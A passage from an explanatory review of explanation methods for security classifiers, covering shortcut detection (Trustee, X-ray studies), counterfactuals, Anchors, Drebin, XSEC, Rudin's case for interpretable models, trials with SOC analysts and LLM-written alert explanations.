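Trustee then produces a report on the tree's main features and their values. An expert has to decide whether these make sense, since a tree may use few features just because the task is easy.

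Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to seven published systems and described four in detail. The F1 score in the table measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | What the tree helped expose | Result of a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise VPN (encrypted tunnel) traffic | About 90% of VPN samples lacked a header that all other samples had, so the same position held unrelated data | F1 fell from 0.955 to 0.398 when the researchers altered the first 128 of 784 bytes |
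| Detect Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak its memory | The recorded attacks never closed their connections, which inflated two features | The classifier missed all 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection |
| Detect several attacks from the individual bits of packets | Attackers sat outside the network and normal users inside, so time-to-live differed | F1 fell from 0.999 to an average of 0.282 on university traffic |
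| Detect Mirai, malware that takes over connected devices | The anomaly score mostly followed the number of packets | Scores fell to normal levels when the researchers spread the packets out |

In the third case, time-to-live also revealed the attackers' operating systems. One attack came from a Windows machine, which starts the counter at 128, and most of the others came from a Linux machine, which starts it at 64. Jacobs and colleagues repeatedly removed the time-to-live bits and other prominent features and retrained the classifier, until only the bits of one optional field remained. It still scored 0.990 on the original dataset. A classifier retrained without one shortcut may therefore just learn another.

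Making a feature less precise may not help either. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) grouped port numbers into broad ranges so that detectors for industrial devices could not memorise individual ports. The detectors still failed on two other datasets. SHAP showed that a decision tree relied most on one port range. That range was 96 times as common in the original attack traffic as in one of the new datasets, and 435 times as common as in the other.

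The VPN case also shows a weakness in Trustee. Its surrogate tree can match a classifier on every ordinary input and still omit most of what the classifier can use. In this case, the tree used only three bytes and matched every decision the network made on the test data. But when Jacobs and colleagues changed those bytes to make VPN traffic look like other traffic, the network's accuracy did not change, because the network could use other shortcuts.

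All seven systems had public code and data, and Jacobs and colleagues do not consider them representative of the field. They also stress that a classifier may still be faulty even if Trustee reveals no faults in it.

### Shortcuts in X-rays

Medical classifiers have the same problem. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Badgeley and colleagues in which a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays relied on the type of scanner. If, for example, a hospital uses one scanner mainly for emergency patients, recognising that scanner is an easy way to predict a fracture. The paper also lists DeGrave and colleagues' work on detecting COVID-19 from X-rays among the cases in which explanations helped to identify a shortcut.

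Most such successes involve a shortcut that someone already suspected. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations also work when nobody knows what to look for. They planted shortcuts in three image datasets: hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled by arthritis severity, and dog photographs labelled by breed. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children in one age group. The other shortcuts were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

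To confirm that a network had learned a shortcut, they measured how often adding it changed the decision to the associated class j:

spurious score = P[ f(x with the shortcut added) = j | f(x) ≠ j ]

The researchers classed networks as faulty if they scored above 0.85 and as sound if they scored below 0.1 for every shortcut. They then used a similarity scale, where 1 means identical, to compare explanations from four gradient-based methods with an ideal explanation that highlighted only the shortcut. The faulty networks' explanations scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag on hand X-rays but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

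False alarms were also common. When networks without the fault were given dog photographs with a tag, their explanations scored 0.73 to 0.81, almost the same as the faulty networks' 0.71 to 0.88. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it.

An auditor who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on such images and concluded that the explanations did not reveal the fault. For three of the four methods, however, the similarity between the networks' explanations of hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale, so the explanations did differ. But an auditor normally has no sound network for comparison and would not know what a difference meant.

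### Could people find an unknown shortcut?

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a trial with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses, and influence functions find the training images that most affected a decision.

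| Explanation shown | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the faulty classifier. But SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubt. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. However, TCAV can test only for concepts that someone has thought of. The participants were not security staff, and a hidden pattern in a table of network measurements could be harder to notice than a tag on a photograph.

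In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued that Adebayo and colleagues' similarity scores are hard to interpret and cannot be compared between types of explanation. They replaced the human with a second classifier, which predicted from an explanation whether it came from a faulty network. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on images of simple shapes and set aside 30 of each for the final test.

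With heatmaps, the second classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise covering the whole image. With influential training examples, it was right 80% to 89% of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time, so explanations evidently contain traces of a shortcut, though people often cannot see those traces. However, the second classifier had learned from networks with the same planted shortcut, so the experiment does not show that it could find a new kind.

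A more recent approach looks for patterns across many explanations. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, collect the sounds that repeatedly appear in a classifier's explanations so that a person can review them. The method reliably found shortcuts, such as a classifier that used laughter to predict applause. The researchers had controlled which false correlations the data contained, so they knew what a correct result would be. A security team could try listing the features that repeatedly appear in explanations of benign files.

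### What an auditor has to add

An explanation can suggest that a classifier relies on a shortcut, but confirming this takes an experiment. For the spurious score, the auditor adds the suspected feature to real files and counts how many verdicts change. In the invented PDF classifier, adding an author name never changes a verdict at the threshold of 0.5. But if the operator raised the threshold to 0.87 to reduce false alarms, an attacker could get a file that scores 0.90 past the classifier just by adding a name. The auditor should therefore repeat the test whenever the threshold changes.

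The altered items must also be realistic. Jacobs and colleagues reran the Heartbleed attack with the original tool and changed only when the connection closed, so they tested on real attacks rather than edited rows of numbers.

To find shortcuts that nobody suspects, an auditor needs data from another source, ideally the network where the classifier will run. Testing on the university traffic would have revealed that the third classifier in the Trustee table failed, even without an explanation, but the tree helped to show why. For instance, the classifier had learned to recognise port scans, in which attackers look for open services, by checking that there was no second packet, but most scans on the university network had one.

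Some methods look for shortcuts during training instead. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes several that assume shortcuts are easier to learn than the relevant features, including one that groups training examples early in training. These methods could give an auditor a list of suspicious items to examine, but a real sign of an attack may also be easy to learn.

Results on new data must also be interpreted carefully. Jacobs and colleagues labelled the university traffic with alerts from a rule-based detector, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Performance can also fall because attacks have changed. A good result means little if the second dataset came from a similar laboratory, because the attackers may again have been outside the network and the normal users inside.

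## Counterfactuals, similar cases and interpretable models

Counterfactual explanations, rules and similar past cases all explain a classifier's decision without dividing its score among features. An auditor can test a classifier directly by adding an author name to a PDF and checking whether the verdict changes. A counterfactual explanation reports the result of such a test to someone else. An interpretable model is meant to need no separate explanation method.

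### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. Because the change should be as small as possible, finding it is an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ t

Here x is the flagged file, x′ is an altered version, d measures the distance between them, and t is the threshold.

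In the invented PDF example, two altered versions of the flagged file tie for nearest if d counts changed features. Removing the JavaScript lowers the score to 0.15, and removing the opening action lowers it to 0.35, both below the threshold of 0.5. The formula gives no basis for choosing between them, and the better choice depends on the reader.

A supplier whose order form needs its script to add up a column would rather remove the opening action. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should see the change that burdens them least, but that organisations rarely know how burdensome each change is, and this can shift as someone tries to follow the advice. An operator who may lower the threshold to 0.3 needs to know about removing the JavaScript, because only that change would then clear the file. An analyst should see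 both counterfactuals, since seeing both shows that the classifier reacts to the combination. Wachter and colleagues likewise suggest giving several different counterfactuals. With 135 features there could be many, so someone still has to select a few.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) calls the choice of distance measure a key challenge, because features use scales that aren't comparable. If the classifier also used file size, trimming 2,000 bytes would count as a distance of 2,000 and removing all JavaScript as a distance of 1. Dividing each feature by its typical spread makes the distances more comparable, but they still don't measure how hard each change is to make.

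Anyone with access to the classifier can check a counterfactual by scoring the altered file, which is one clear advantage over feature attributions. But counterfactuals still describe only the classifier. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn. Even if a different birthday would end that trust, this is no evidence about the person's honesty.

### Why the altered file must be possible

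Removing JavaScript from a real PDF changes several measurements at once. If a search sets only one of the 135-feature classifier's two JavaScript counts to zero, it describes a file that cannot exist. Neither the supplier nor an attacker can send such a file, so a developer who treats it as a way past the detector would be fixing a weakness nobody can exploit.

Wachter and colleagues suggest changing related variables together, such as income and career, to keep the result realistic. For a PDF, the safest check is to edit the file itself, confirm that it still opens, extract its features again and rescore it. Another option is to pick the most similar real file that the classifier passed, although it may differ from the flagged one in dozens of ways.

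### DeepAID: the nearest normal version

Some detectors learn only from normal data and flag whatever deviates from it. They have never seen an attack, so they cannot have learned which features indicate one. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAID*, therefore ask why the detector does not accept an item as normal. Their method searches for a reference, a nearby version of the item that the detector would accept, and presents the differences as the explanation. For a table of features, it solves

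minimise ‖x\* − x°‖₂ + λ‖x\* − x°‖₀, subject to E(x\*) < t and 0 ≤ x\*ᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

where x° is the anomaly and x\* is the reference. The first term is the straight-line distance between them, the second counts the features that differ, and λ sets the balance. The detector has learned to reproduce normal data, so its error E is small for normal items and large for strange ones. The last condition keeps each rescaled feature within its valid range.

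DeepAID searches in rounds because an exact search for the fewest changes would take too long. In each round, it adjusts the reference using gradients, keeps the most effective change and resets the other features to the anomaly's values. The goal is a reference just inside the threshold.

For logs, DeepAID replaces events. DeepLog flags a sequence when the last event is unexpected, so DeepAID first determines whether that event or an earlier one caused the alert. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, DeepAID replaced the last event, a failure to transfer a block of data, with a routine message about a process ending. In another, it replaced the first event, an update to the map of stored blocks, with the receipt of a block. Han and colleagues think DeepLog probably flagged that sequence because no block operation came before the update.

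Bhusal and colleagues tried DeepAID on the anomalous log on which the attribution methods had disagreed. DeepAID produced a reference log that the network would classify as normal by changing only the final event, from an exception to "verification succeeded". This single change is easier to read than seven conflicting sets of weights. However, the reference kept the ten events before it, including five exceptions and an interruption, and few administrators would call such a log normal.

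For network traffic, too, the search checks only that each feature stays in range. It can change a connection's average packet length over one second without changing the average over three seconds, although the two averages cover some of the same packets.

The differences can still help a developer. In some false alarms from the network detector Kitsune, features that measure how packet sizes vary together had values of about 10²⁸, compared with 1 to 10 in the reference. Han and colleagues found that Kitsune's code only approximated these features. After they replaced the approximation with an exact calculation, false alarms fell from 1,556 to 79, while correct detections fell only from 66,597 to 66,476.

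To measure fidelity, Han and colleagues replaced only the features an explanation listed and counted how many anomalies then passed as normal. DeepAID did much better than the other methods, especially when the explanations listed few features. References taken from real training data did poorly. But the measure favours DeepAID, which searches for this kind of change, and it doesn't account for the fact that real references are possible inputs.

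### Rules that are enough for the verdict

A counterfactual gives a change that would reverse the verdict, whereas a rule can give conditions that are enough to keep it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, call such a rule an anchor. Its precision is

precision(R) = P[ f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies R ]

where f gives the label, x is the file and z is an altered copy. Coverage is the share of inputs to which the rule applies. The method tests candidate rules on altered copies and looks for one that is precise enough.

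For the flagged PDF, the rule "JavaScript and an opening action" is 100% precise and covers two of the eight possible files. The rule "JavaScript" covers four files, and the classifier flags two of them, so the rule is 50% precise if all files are equally common. But if 95% of the copies with JavaScript also have an opening action, the shorter rule is 95% precise. A SOC that asks for 95% precision could then get an explanation that omits the opening action. Like LIME's weights, the rule depends on how the method makes its copies.

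A rule can also be based on a missing feature. In the example, the absence of JavaScript is enough to classify any file as benign, a reason that LIME and SHAP normally cannot give. But rules can also fail to explain why an item is benign. For most of the benign Android apps that Warnecke and colleagues studied, so few altered copies were classified as malicious that a rule with no conditions would be more than 95% precise but explain nothing.

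Anchors has further limits, according to the Alan Turing Institute's guide to the method. It has to divide numerical features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. It may find no rule if the required precision is too high, and it needs many samples when there are many features.

The same team's earlier paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), describes coverage as how often people think they can predict a model's behaviour, and precision as how often those predictions are right. In the *Anchors* user study, participants predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort with anchors than with linear explanations or no explanation. An analyst instead has to predict whether a file is dangerous.

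### Similar past cases

Most practitioners in the interviews welcomed retrieval of similar cases, which can help with that task because someone may already have investigated the old files. The software represents each file as a list of numbers, either its original features or the output of one of the network's inner layers, and returns the past files whose numbers are closest to those of the new file. If it uses the original features, it finds files that look alike, but their representations inside the classifier may not be similar.

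The order form and the attack in the PDF example have identical features, so a search for either one returns the same cases. If 14 of the 20 nearest past files were malicious and six were order forms, the analyst learns that the three features cannot distinguish an attack from an order form. A feature attribution would not show this. The search is useful only if the past verdicts came from investigations, because verdicts from the classifier itself would add no independent evidence.

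Han and colleagues built Distiller, a tool that matches new anomalies to analysts' comments on old ones. It divides the values in each DeepAID explanation into ranges and records which ranges led to which comment. In their example, an analyst labels one anomaly "scanning". A second anomaly shares one of three ranges with the first and matches that label with a score of 0.33. After the analyst labels the second one "port scan", each anomaly matches its own label with a score of 0.83.

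With five types of attack and 200 examples of each, Distiller had an F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.978 on test data using 15 features per explanation, compared with 0.688 for a random forest and 0.864 for a small neural network. In a separate test, ten stored false positives were enough to cut Kitsune's false positive rate from 8% to zero. But the comments came from the datasets' labels, and real analysts disagree and make mistakes, so a SOC should expect worse results.

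### Drebin: a score anyone can add up

The Android malware detector Drebin, from which the neural network Drebin+ took its features, is an early example of a security classifier with its own explanations. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, collected about 545,000 of these yes/no features. Training gives each feature s a weight wₛ, and an app's score is the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

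f(x) = Σ wₛ, over every feature s in the app x

Drebin flags an app if the weights of the app's features add up to more than a threshold. Most of the 545,000 features are absent from any one app, so they add nothing to the sum. To explain an alert, Drebin picks the app's features with the largest weights and inserts them into prepared sentences, such as "App uses hardware feature camera."

Drebin caught 94% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, in tests on 123,453 ordinary apps and 5,560 malicious ones. It also beat nine of ten popular antivirus scanners. Good scores do not show that the model's weights are sensible. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues observe that evaluations of such detectors generally overlook why anyone should consider the models reliable.

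The weights are exactly what the model uses, but the short list omits features that counted towards a benign verdict, and it can omit many small weights that together decided the case. Related features also share weight. For example, an app that sends text messages needs the permission to do so and contains the function call that sends them, and training can divide the weight between these two features in different ways with almost the same accuracy. Rudin acknowledges that even simple linear models have this problem when features are correlated.

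A sum of feature weights also has no term for combinations of features. Arp and colleagues would have preferred logical rules, such as "permission to send texts and telephone hardware", but considered them too hard to learn from real data. A linear PDF classifier could give JavaScript and an opening action a weight of 0.3 each and flag files that score above 0.5. It would then correctly flag files with both features but not files with only one. But it would also flag files that combine JavaScript with any other feature weighted 0.3.

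### XSEC: masks and prototypes

XSEC, the network that Shreekumar and colleagues published in 2026, can learn combinations. It compares parts of each file with learned patterns called prototypes, ten for each class. The PDF version therefore has ten malicious prototypes and ten benign ones. It classifies a file x in four steps:

1. **Masks.** Each prototype j has a mask mⱼ, a list of values close to 0 or 1 that selects a few features. Multiplying the file by the mask, qⱼ = x ⊙ mⱼ, sets all the other features to zero.
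2. **Encoding.** A neural network turns the selected features into a new list of numbers, f(qⱼ).
3. **Similarity.** XSEC measures the distance dⱼ between that list and the prototype, and converts it to a score: sⱼ = log[(dⱼ² + 1) / (dⱼ² + ε)].
4. **Classification.** A final layer combines the similarity scores into a probability for each class.

The constant ε prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.01, an exact match scores 4.6, a distance of 1 scores 0.7 and a distance of 3 scores 0.1, so only close matches have much effect.

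Training rewards correct labels and penalises masks that select many features, resemble each other or contain values between 0 and 1. After training, the masks and prototypes are the same for every file.

To explain a verdict, XSEC takes the best-matching prototypes of the predicted class and adds up their masks, each multiplied by its similarity score:

w = Σ sⱼmⱼ

Suppose a version for the three-feature example flags a PDF that best matches two prototypes. One contains JavaScript and an opening action and has a score of 2.0. The other contains JavaScript and an author name and has a score of 0.5. JavaScript is in both prototypes, so its weight is the sum of their scores, 2.5. The opening action gets a weight of 2.0 and the author name 0.5.

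These weights reveal less than Drebin's. They are never negative, so the author name looks like evidence of malware even if it made the network less likely to predict malware. Each mask gives all its features equal credit, although some may not affect the encoder's output. The explanation also leaves out the final layer's weights and matches with the other class's prototypes. The masks show which features could affect a match, but not how the encoder uses them, because it is still an ordinary neural network.

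This may be why XSEC did not perform best in every fidelity test, although a fully readable model might be expected to. It still did consistently better than LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient. Its explanations were also harder to manipulate than LIME's in one attack on the phishing detector, but Shreekumar and colleagues say this does not establish general robustness.

### What less accuracy costs at a million files a day

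Shreekumar and colleagues compared XSEC with ordinary neural networks on the same data.

| Task | XSEC accuracy | Ordinary network accuracy | XSEC false positives | Ordinary network false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 98.95% | 99.85% | 0.70% | 0.10% |
| Phishing websites | 93.85% | 96.10% | 7.10% | 3.80% |
| Network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.42% | 1.10% | 0.95% |
| Windows malware families | 94.79% | 95.72% | 1.32% | 1.09% |
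| Types of network attack | 99.92% | 99.92% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

They describe the loss of accuracy as small, but it would matter to a mail provider that scanned a million PDFs a day, 100 of them malicious. At these rates, XSEC would flag about 7,000 harmless files a day and the ordinary network about 1,000. If each alert takes 8 to 20 minutes to check, the extra 6,000 would take 800 to 2,000 hours of work a day, more than any explanation could save. XSEC would also miss one or two malicious files a day, while the ordinary network would miss about one every five days.

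The size of the gap is uncertain because the test set contained only about 1,000 harmless PDFs. XSEC flagged seven of them and the ordinary network one. With so few errors, plausible daily totals range from about 2,800 to 14,400 false alarms for XSEC and from 25 to 5,600 for the ordinary network.

The loss also depends on the number of prototypes per class. With 20 instead of ten, XSEC reached 99.70% accuracy on PDFs and flagged none of the 1,000 harmless ones, though a sample of that size means there could still be up to about 3,000 false alarms a day. With the extra prototypes, fidelity fell slightly on PDFs and much more on the two network datasets. With only three prototypes per class, XSEC labelled every PDF malicious.

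### The dispute over interpretable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant parole, should not rely on black boxes with post-hoc explanations. An explanation model that always agreed with the black box could replace it, but one that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader cannot tell which ones. This objection applies most directly to surrogates, since a checked counterfactual is true for that file. But Rudin also objects that explanations leave out too much, and this applies to a single counterfactual as well.

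Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and the team improved accuracy more by using interpretable results to correct its data. COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, uses more than 130 factors but is about as accurate as three short rules based on age, sex and past offences.

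Rudin argues that finite data usually allow many models with almost the same accuracy, which together are called a Rashomon set. The larger the set, the more likely it is to contain an interpretable model. This conjecture is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for a given malware dataset, and finding one can be hard.

A difference of 1% is also much more serious in malware detection, where it could mean 10,000 extra errors per million files. One of Rudin's methods for learning short rule lists minimises

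share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the method gives up as much as one percentage point of accuracy to shorten the list by one rule. Limiting that loss to ten extra errors per million files would require λ = 0.00001, and the list might then become too long to read.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) sets a stricter standard for high-stakes decisions, which is that developers should aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box. XSEC meets this standard for types of network attack, but it does not meet it for PDFs or phishing with ten prototypes per class.

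Raw data is the most serious difficulty for interpretable models. Bhusal and colleagues note that complex networks often outperform simpler models on data such as system logs. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for pixels and sound, and the same is probably true of program code. One option is to extract meaningful features first, as Drebin does, but the detector then depends on what the extraction captures. Arp and colleagues acknowledge that Drebin may miss malware that disguises its code or loads it later.

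Rudin's other reply is to build the explanation into the network. ProtoPNet, for example, identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, and is about as accurate as the network it was built from. Shreekumar and colleagues adapted it to their five security datasets, where its accuracy was at most 0.05 percentage points below that of the ordinary networks and sometimes higher. But they had to use gradients to obtain its feature weights, so the adapted version lost much of the original's readability.

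Using many features causes a similar conflict. When Shreekumar and colleagues gave XSEC 500 features of Windows malware instead of 100, accuracy rose from 94.79% to 96.36%, but fidelity was better with fewer features. Rudin suggests models that are long overall but provide a short reason in each case. A detector could contain hundreds of rules such as "JavaScript and an opening action" and show the analyst only one that applies. SOCs already use hand-written rules of this kind, but their staff cannot always interpret them.

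Vendors may object that a readable model is easier to evade. Rudin replies that if people can game a system, its designers probably chose poor measures. In Rudin's example, a good credit score should be hard to get without being creditworthy. This argument holds for features that an attack needs, such as permission to send text messages in malware that texts premium numbers, but not for author names and fonts, which attackers can add effortlessly.

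As a compromise, Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A SOC could ask its vendors for this, along with false positive rates measured on enough harmless files to distinguish 0.1% from 0.7%.

### Readable weights on obscure features

An analyst may learn little from an interpretable model, even if it loses no accuracy. Rudin's argument depends on features having a natural meaning, and many security features have none to an analyst. For example, a linear PDF classifier might report "number of US-letter-sized boxes: +0.3". The analyst would know what the model counted but not why that count suggests malware, and the reason may be an accident of the training data.

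Drebin's prepared sentences help with permissions and hardware, which most Android users recognise. A sentence such as "App uses suspicious API call Cipher.getInstance" helps less. Malware often uses this call to disguise its code, but an analyst who does not already know that will not learn it from the sentence or the feature's weight.

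## Whether explanations help security analysts decide

An explanation is worth showing to analysts only if it helps them decide better or faster. Most researchers studying explanations in security have instead measured properties such as fidelity, or asked people what they would like, as Mink and colleagues did in interviews. In 2025 and 2026 several teams ran trials and counted right and wrong decisions, but few of these trials can separate the effect of the explanation from the effects of everything else on the screen.

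### What a sound trial needs

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see the classifier's verdict and its explanation to people who see only the verdict. If the comparison group sees neither, any improvement may come from the verdict alone.

The trial also needs to include cases in which the classifier is wrong and report their results separately. Suppose a classifier is right about 900 of 1,000 alerts, and analysts who see only its verdicts accept 80% of the correct ones and 80% of the incorrect ones. They decide correctly on 720 of the 900 and on 20 of the other 100, which is 74% overall. Suppose a persuasive explanation then raises both acceptance rates to 95%. The analysts' accuracy rises to 86%, but they catch only five of the classifier's 100 errors instead of 20. Reporting only overall accuracy would make this explanation look like a success.

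Finally, studies should test working analysts on realistic alerts. Students may not know what is normal on a company's network, and they lose nothing if they miss an attack.

### Phishing emails with planted errors

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, comes close to this standard. Bono works for Microsoft and tested a Microsoft product, an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. The participants were 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 real emails and earned more for fast, accurate work. Bono divided them at random into three groups:

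- 52 analysts saw the emails in random order, with no AI.
- 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a file with a short written explanation. The emails that the agent considered malicious came first.
- 59 got the emails in the same order as the second group, but without verdicts, explanations or any mention of AI.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some by reversing verdicts and attaching explanations that suited the emails. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each set of 25 emails contained one threat marked safe and one harmless email marked malicious. Bono told the analysts who had the agent that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "safe" verdicts were correct.

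The table gives the share of answers that matched the agent's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts would have given the same answer anyway.

| Agent's verdict | Truth | Analysts with the agent | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Safe | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Safe | Malicious | 46% | 17% |

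Only the differences for "safe" verdicts were statistically significant. Analysts with the agent recognised more of the harmless emails, but they missed 46% of the threats that it had wrongly marked safe, compared with 17% in the control group. In 25 emails, that means about four fewer false alarms and 0.3 more missed threats. A SOC would be worse off with the agent if it considered one missed threat worse than about 14 false alarms, as many would. A more accurate agent would improve this trade-off, because fewer of its "safe" verdicts would be wrong.

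Bono concludes that analysts should not review "safe" verdicts, since they mostly agree with them, and that the software should close those emails automatically, as the product already does. Bono estimates that analysts who reviewed only the emails marked malicious would find 6.5 times as many threats per minute as the control group. However, more than half of the analysts with the agent still caught the planted threat, and automatic closing removes that check.

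Closing the "safe" emails accounts for 83% of the gain in speed, and the verdicts and explanations together account for the other 17%. No group saw verdicts without explanations, so the trial can't show how much the explanations contributed to that 17%, or to the missed threats. The word "safe" alone may have misled analysts. The explanation was in a separate file, and Bono does not report how many analysts opened it.

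Bono also argues that analysts did not uncritically accept the "malicious" verdicts, because they agreed with them about as often as the control group would have and spent 53% more time on each malicious email. But the explanations did not help analysts recognise false alarms. The analysts accepted 54% of the false "malicious" verdicts, and 48% of the control group made the same mistake without prompting.

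### Trials that compare displays

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Mona Rajhans of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks compared four ways to explain an AI's recommendation. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in security. Each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation.

| Display | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed first decision |
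|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bars | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactuals, some with sliders | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid: confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

Participants did significantly better with counterfactuals or the hybrid than with confidence bars or reasons alone. The hybrid's lead over counterfactuals was about four decisions out of 96, which could easily be chance. Participants found counterfactuals the most tiring, which would matter more over a full shift than over 16 alerts.

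The study had no condition without an explanation. The confidence bars come closest, since a confidence score is part of a classifier's normal output, but participants could also hover over them to see how the score would change with different data. More importantly, Rajhans does not report how often the recommendations were wrong, or how participants did when they were. The better displays may simply have persuaded participants to accept more recommendations. Trust scores rose from 54 with confidence bars to 78 with the hybrid, along with accuracy. Rajhans calls this measure "trust calibration", but a trust questionnaire measures how much people trust a system, not whether that trust is deserved.

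Rajhans's participants also took only about 20 seconds per decision. An ordinary ticket takes minutes, and analysts spend much of that time gathering evidence that the participants already had.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that chooses which features of a network connection an analyst should look at. The assistant learned by imitating simulated analysts, because the team had no records of real investigations. The 13 participants were not SOC analysts, and 12 had never used an intrusion detection system. Their accuracy rose from 65.4% with all the features to 86.5% with only the chosen ones, and their average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds.

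Participants saw SHAP values in both conditions, and only the selection of features differed. The improvement therefore supports showing people fewer, better-chosen features, but the trial provides no evidence on whether SHAP values help.

Singh and colleagues, unlike Rajhans, report results separately for alerts that the classifier got wrong. Participants gave 11 more correct answers out of 52 with the chosen features than with all the features. Seven of those 11 were about harmless connections that the classifier had mistaken for attacks. Nobody classified these connections correctly when shown all the features. This is encouraging, but each person saw only one such alert per condition, and the comparison used only two in total.

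Participants made better decisions with the chosen features, but on average they trusted the AI and its explanations slightly less (4.95 out of 7, against 5.23). In a third condition, they could switch between the chosen features and all of them, and their accuracy fell back to 65.4%. That condition always came last and used different alerts, so tiredness or harder alerts may explain the drop.

### How a language model writes an explanation

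Language models can turn an alert into ordinary sentences. The process usually has four steps:

1. Software collects the alert's data, such as the feature values and the verdict, and sometimes an attribution from SHAP or LIME.
2. It may add reference material, such as descriptions of the features or part of a technical standard.
3. It combines all this into a prompt that asks for an explanation.
4. The language model writes a text that fits the prompt and what it learned in training.

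The classifier plays no part in the last step, when the language model writes the explanation. If the prompt contains only the feature values and the verdict, the model can give a plausible reason why such a file might be dangerous, but the prompt doesn't show which features the classifier used. If the classifier flagged a PDF because of its page size, the explanation might well be about JavaScript instead. If the prompt also includes an attribution, the explanation can at least report that attribution, including any errors in it.

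Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Explain AI?* (2026), measured how far such stories differ from attributions. They trained classifiers on three network-intrusion datasets, then gave two language models a description of each classifier, 50 rows of data and 50 predictions, and asked them to name the most influential features. On average, 67% of GPT-5's top three features were also among the top features from SHAP and LIME. For GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers, the figure was 33%.

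These averages overstate how well the models did, because one dataset had only six features, so three picked at random would overlap by 50% on average. On that dataset, GPT-5 scored 67% and GPT-OSS-20B scored 33%, which is worse than guessing. On the dataset with 41 features, GPT-5 got one of three right and GPT-OSS-20B got none. Both models overrated the "user agent", the name a browser or other program uses to identify itself, although SHAP gave it almost no importance. They probably chose it because an odd user agent is a believable reason to suspect a bot.

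Freitas and colleagues report, without giving a score, that the explanations matched SHAP and LIME much more closely when the prompt included SHAP values and LIME rules. This is unsurprising, because the explanations were compared with information already in the prompt.

The team then asked 38 people to compare three explanations of a classifier. Three preferred the SHAP and LIME charts alone, while 35 preferred text that a language model had written from those charts. Only six participants had advanced knowledge of security, and none had to make a decision about an alert.

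An earlier experiment, *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection* (Ziems, Liu and colleagues, 2023), did test understanding. It used language models to explain a decision tree's decisions and to add outside knowledge about why a feature might matter. *eX-NIDS* (2025) reports that readers of these explanations scored 39.5% higher on a quiz about the tree's decisions than people given explanations as rules, but notes that the experiment did not rigorously check whether the explanations were correct.

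### Faithful to what?

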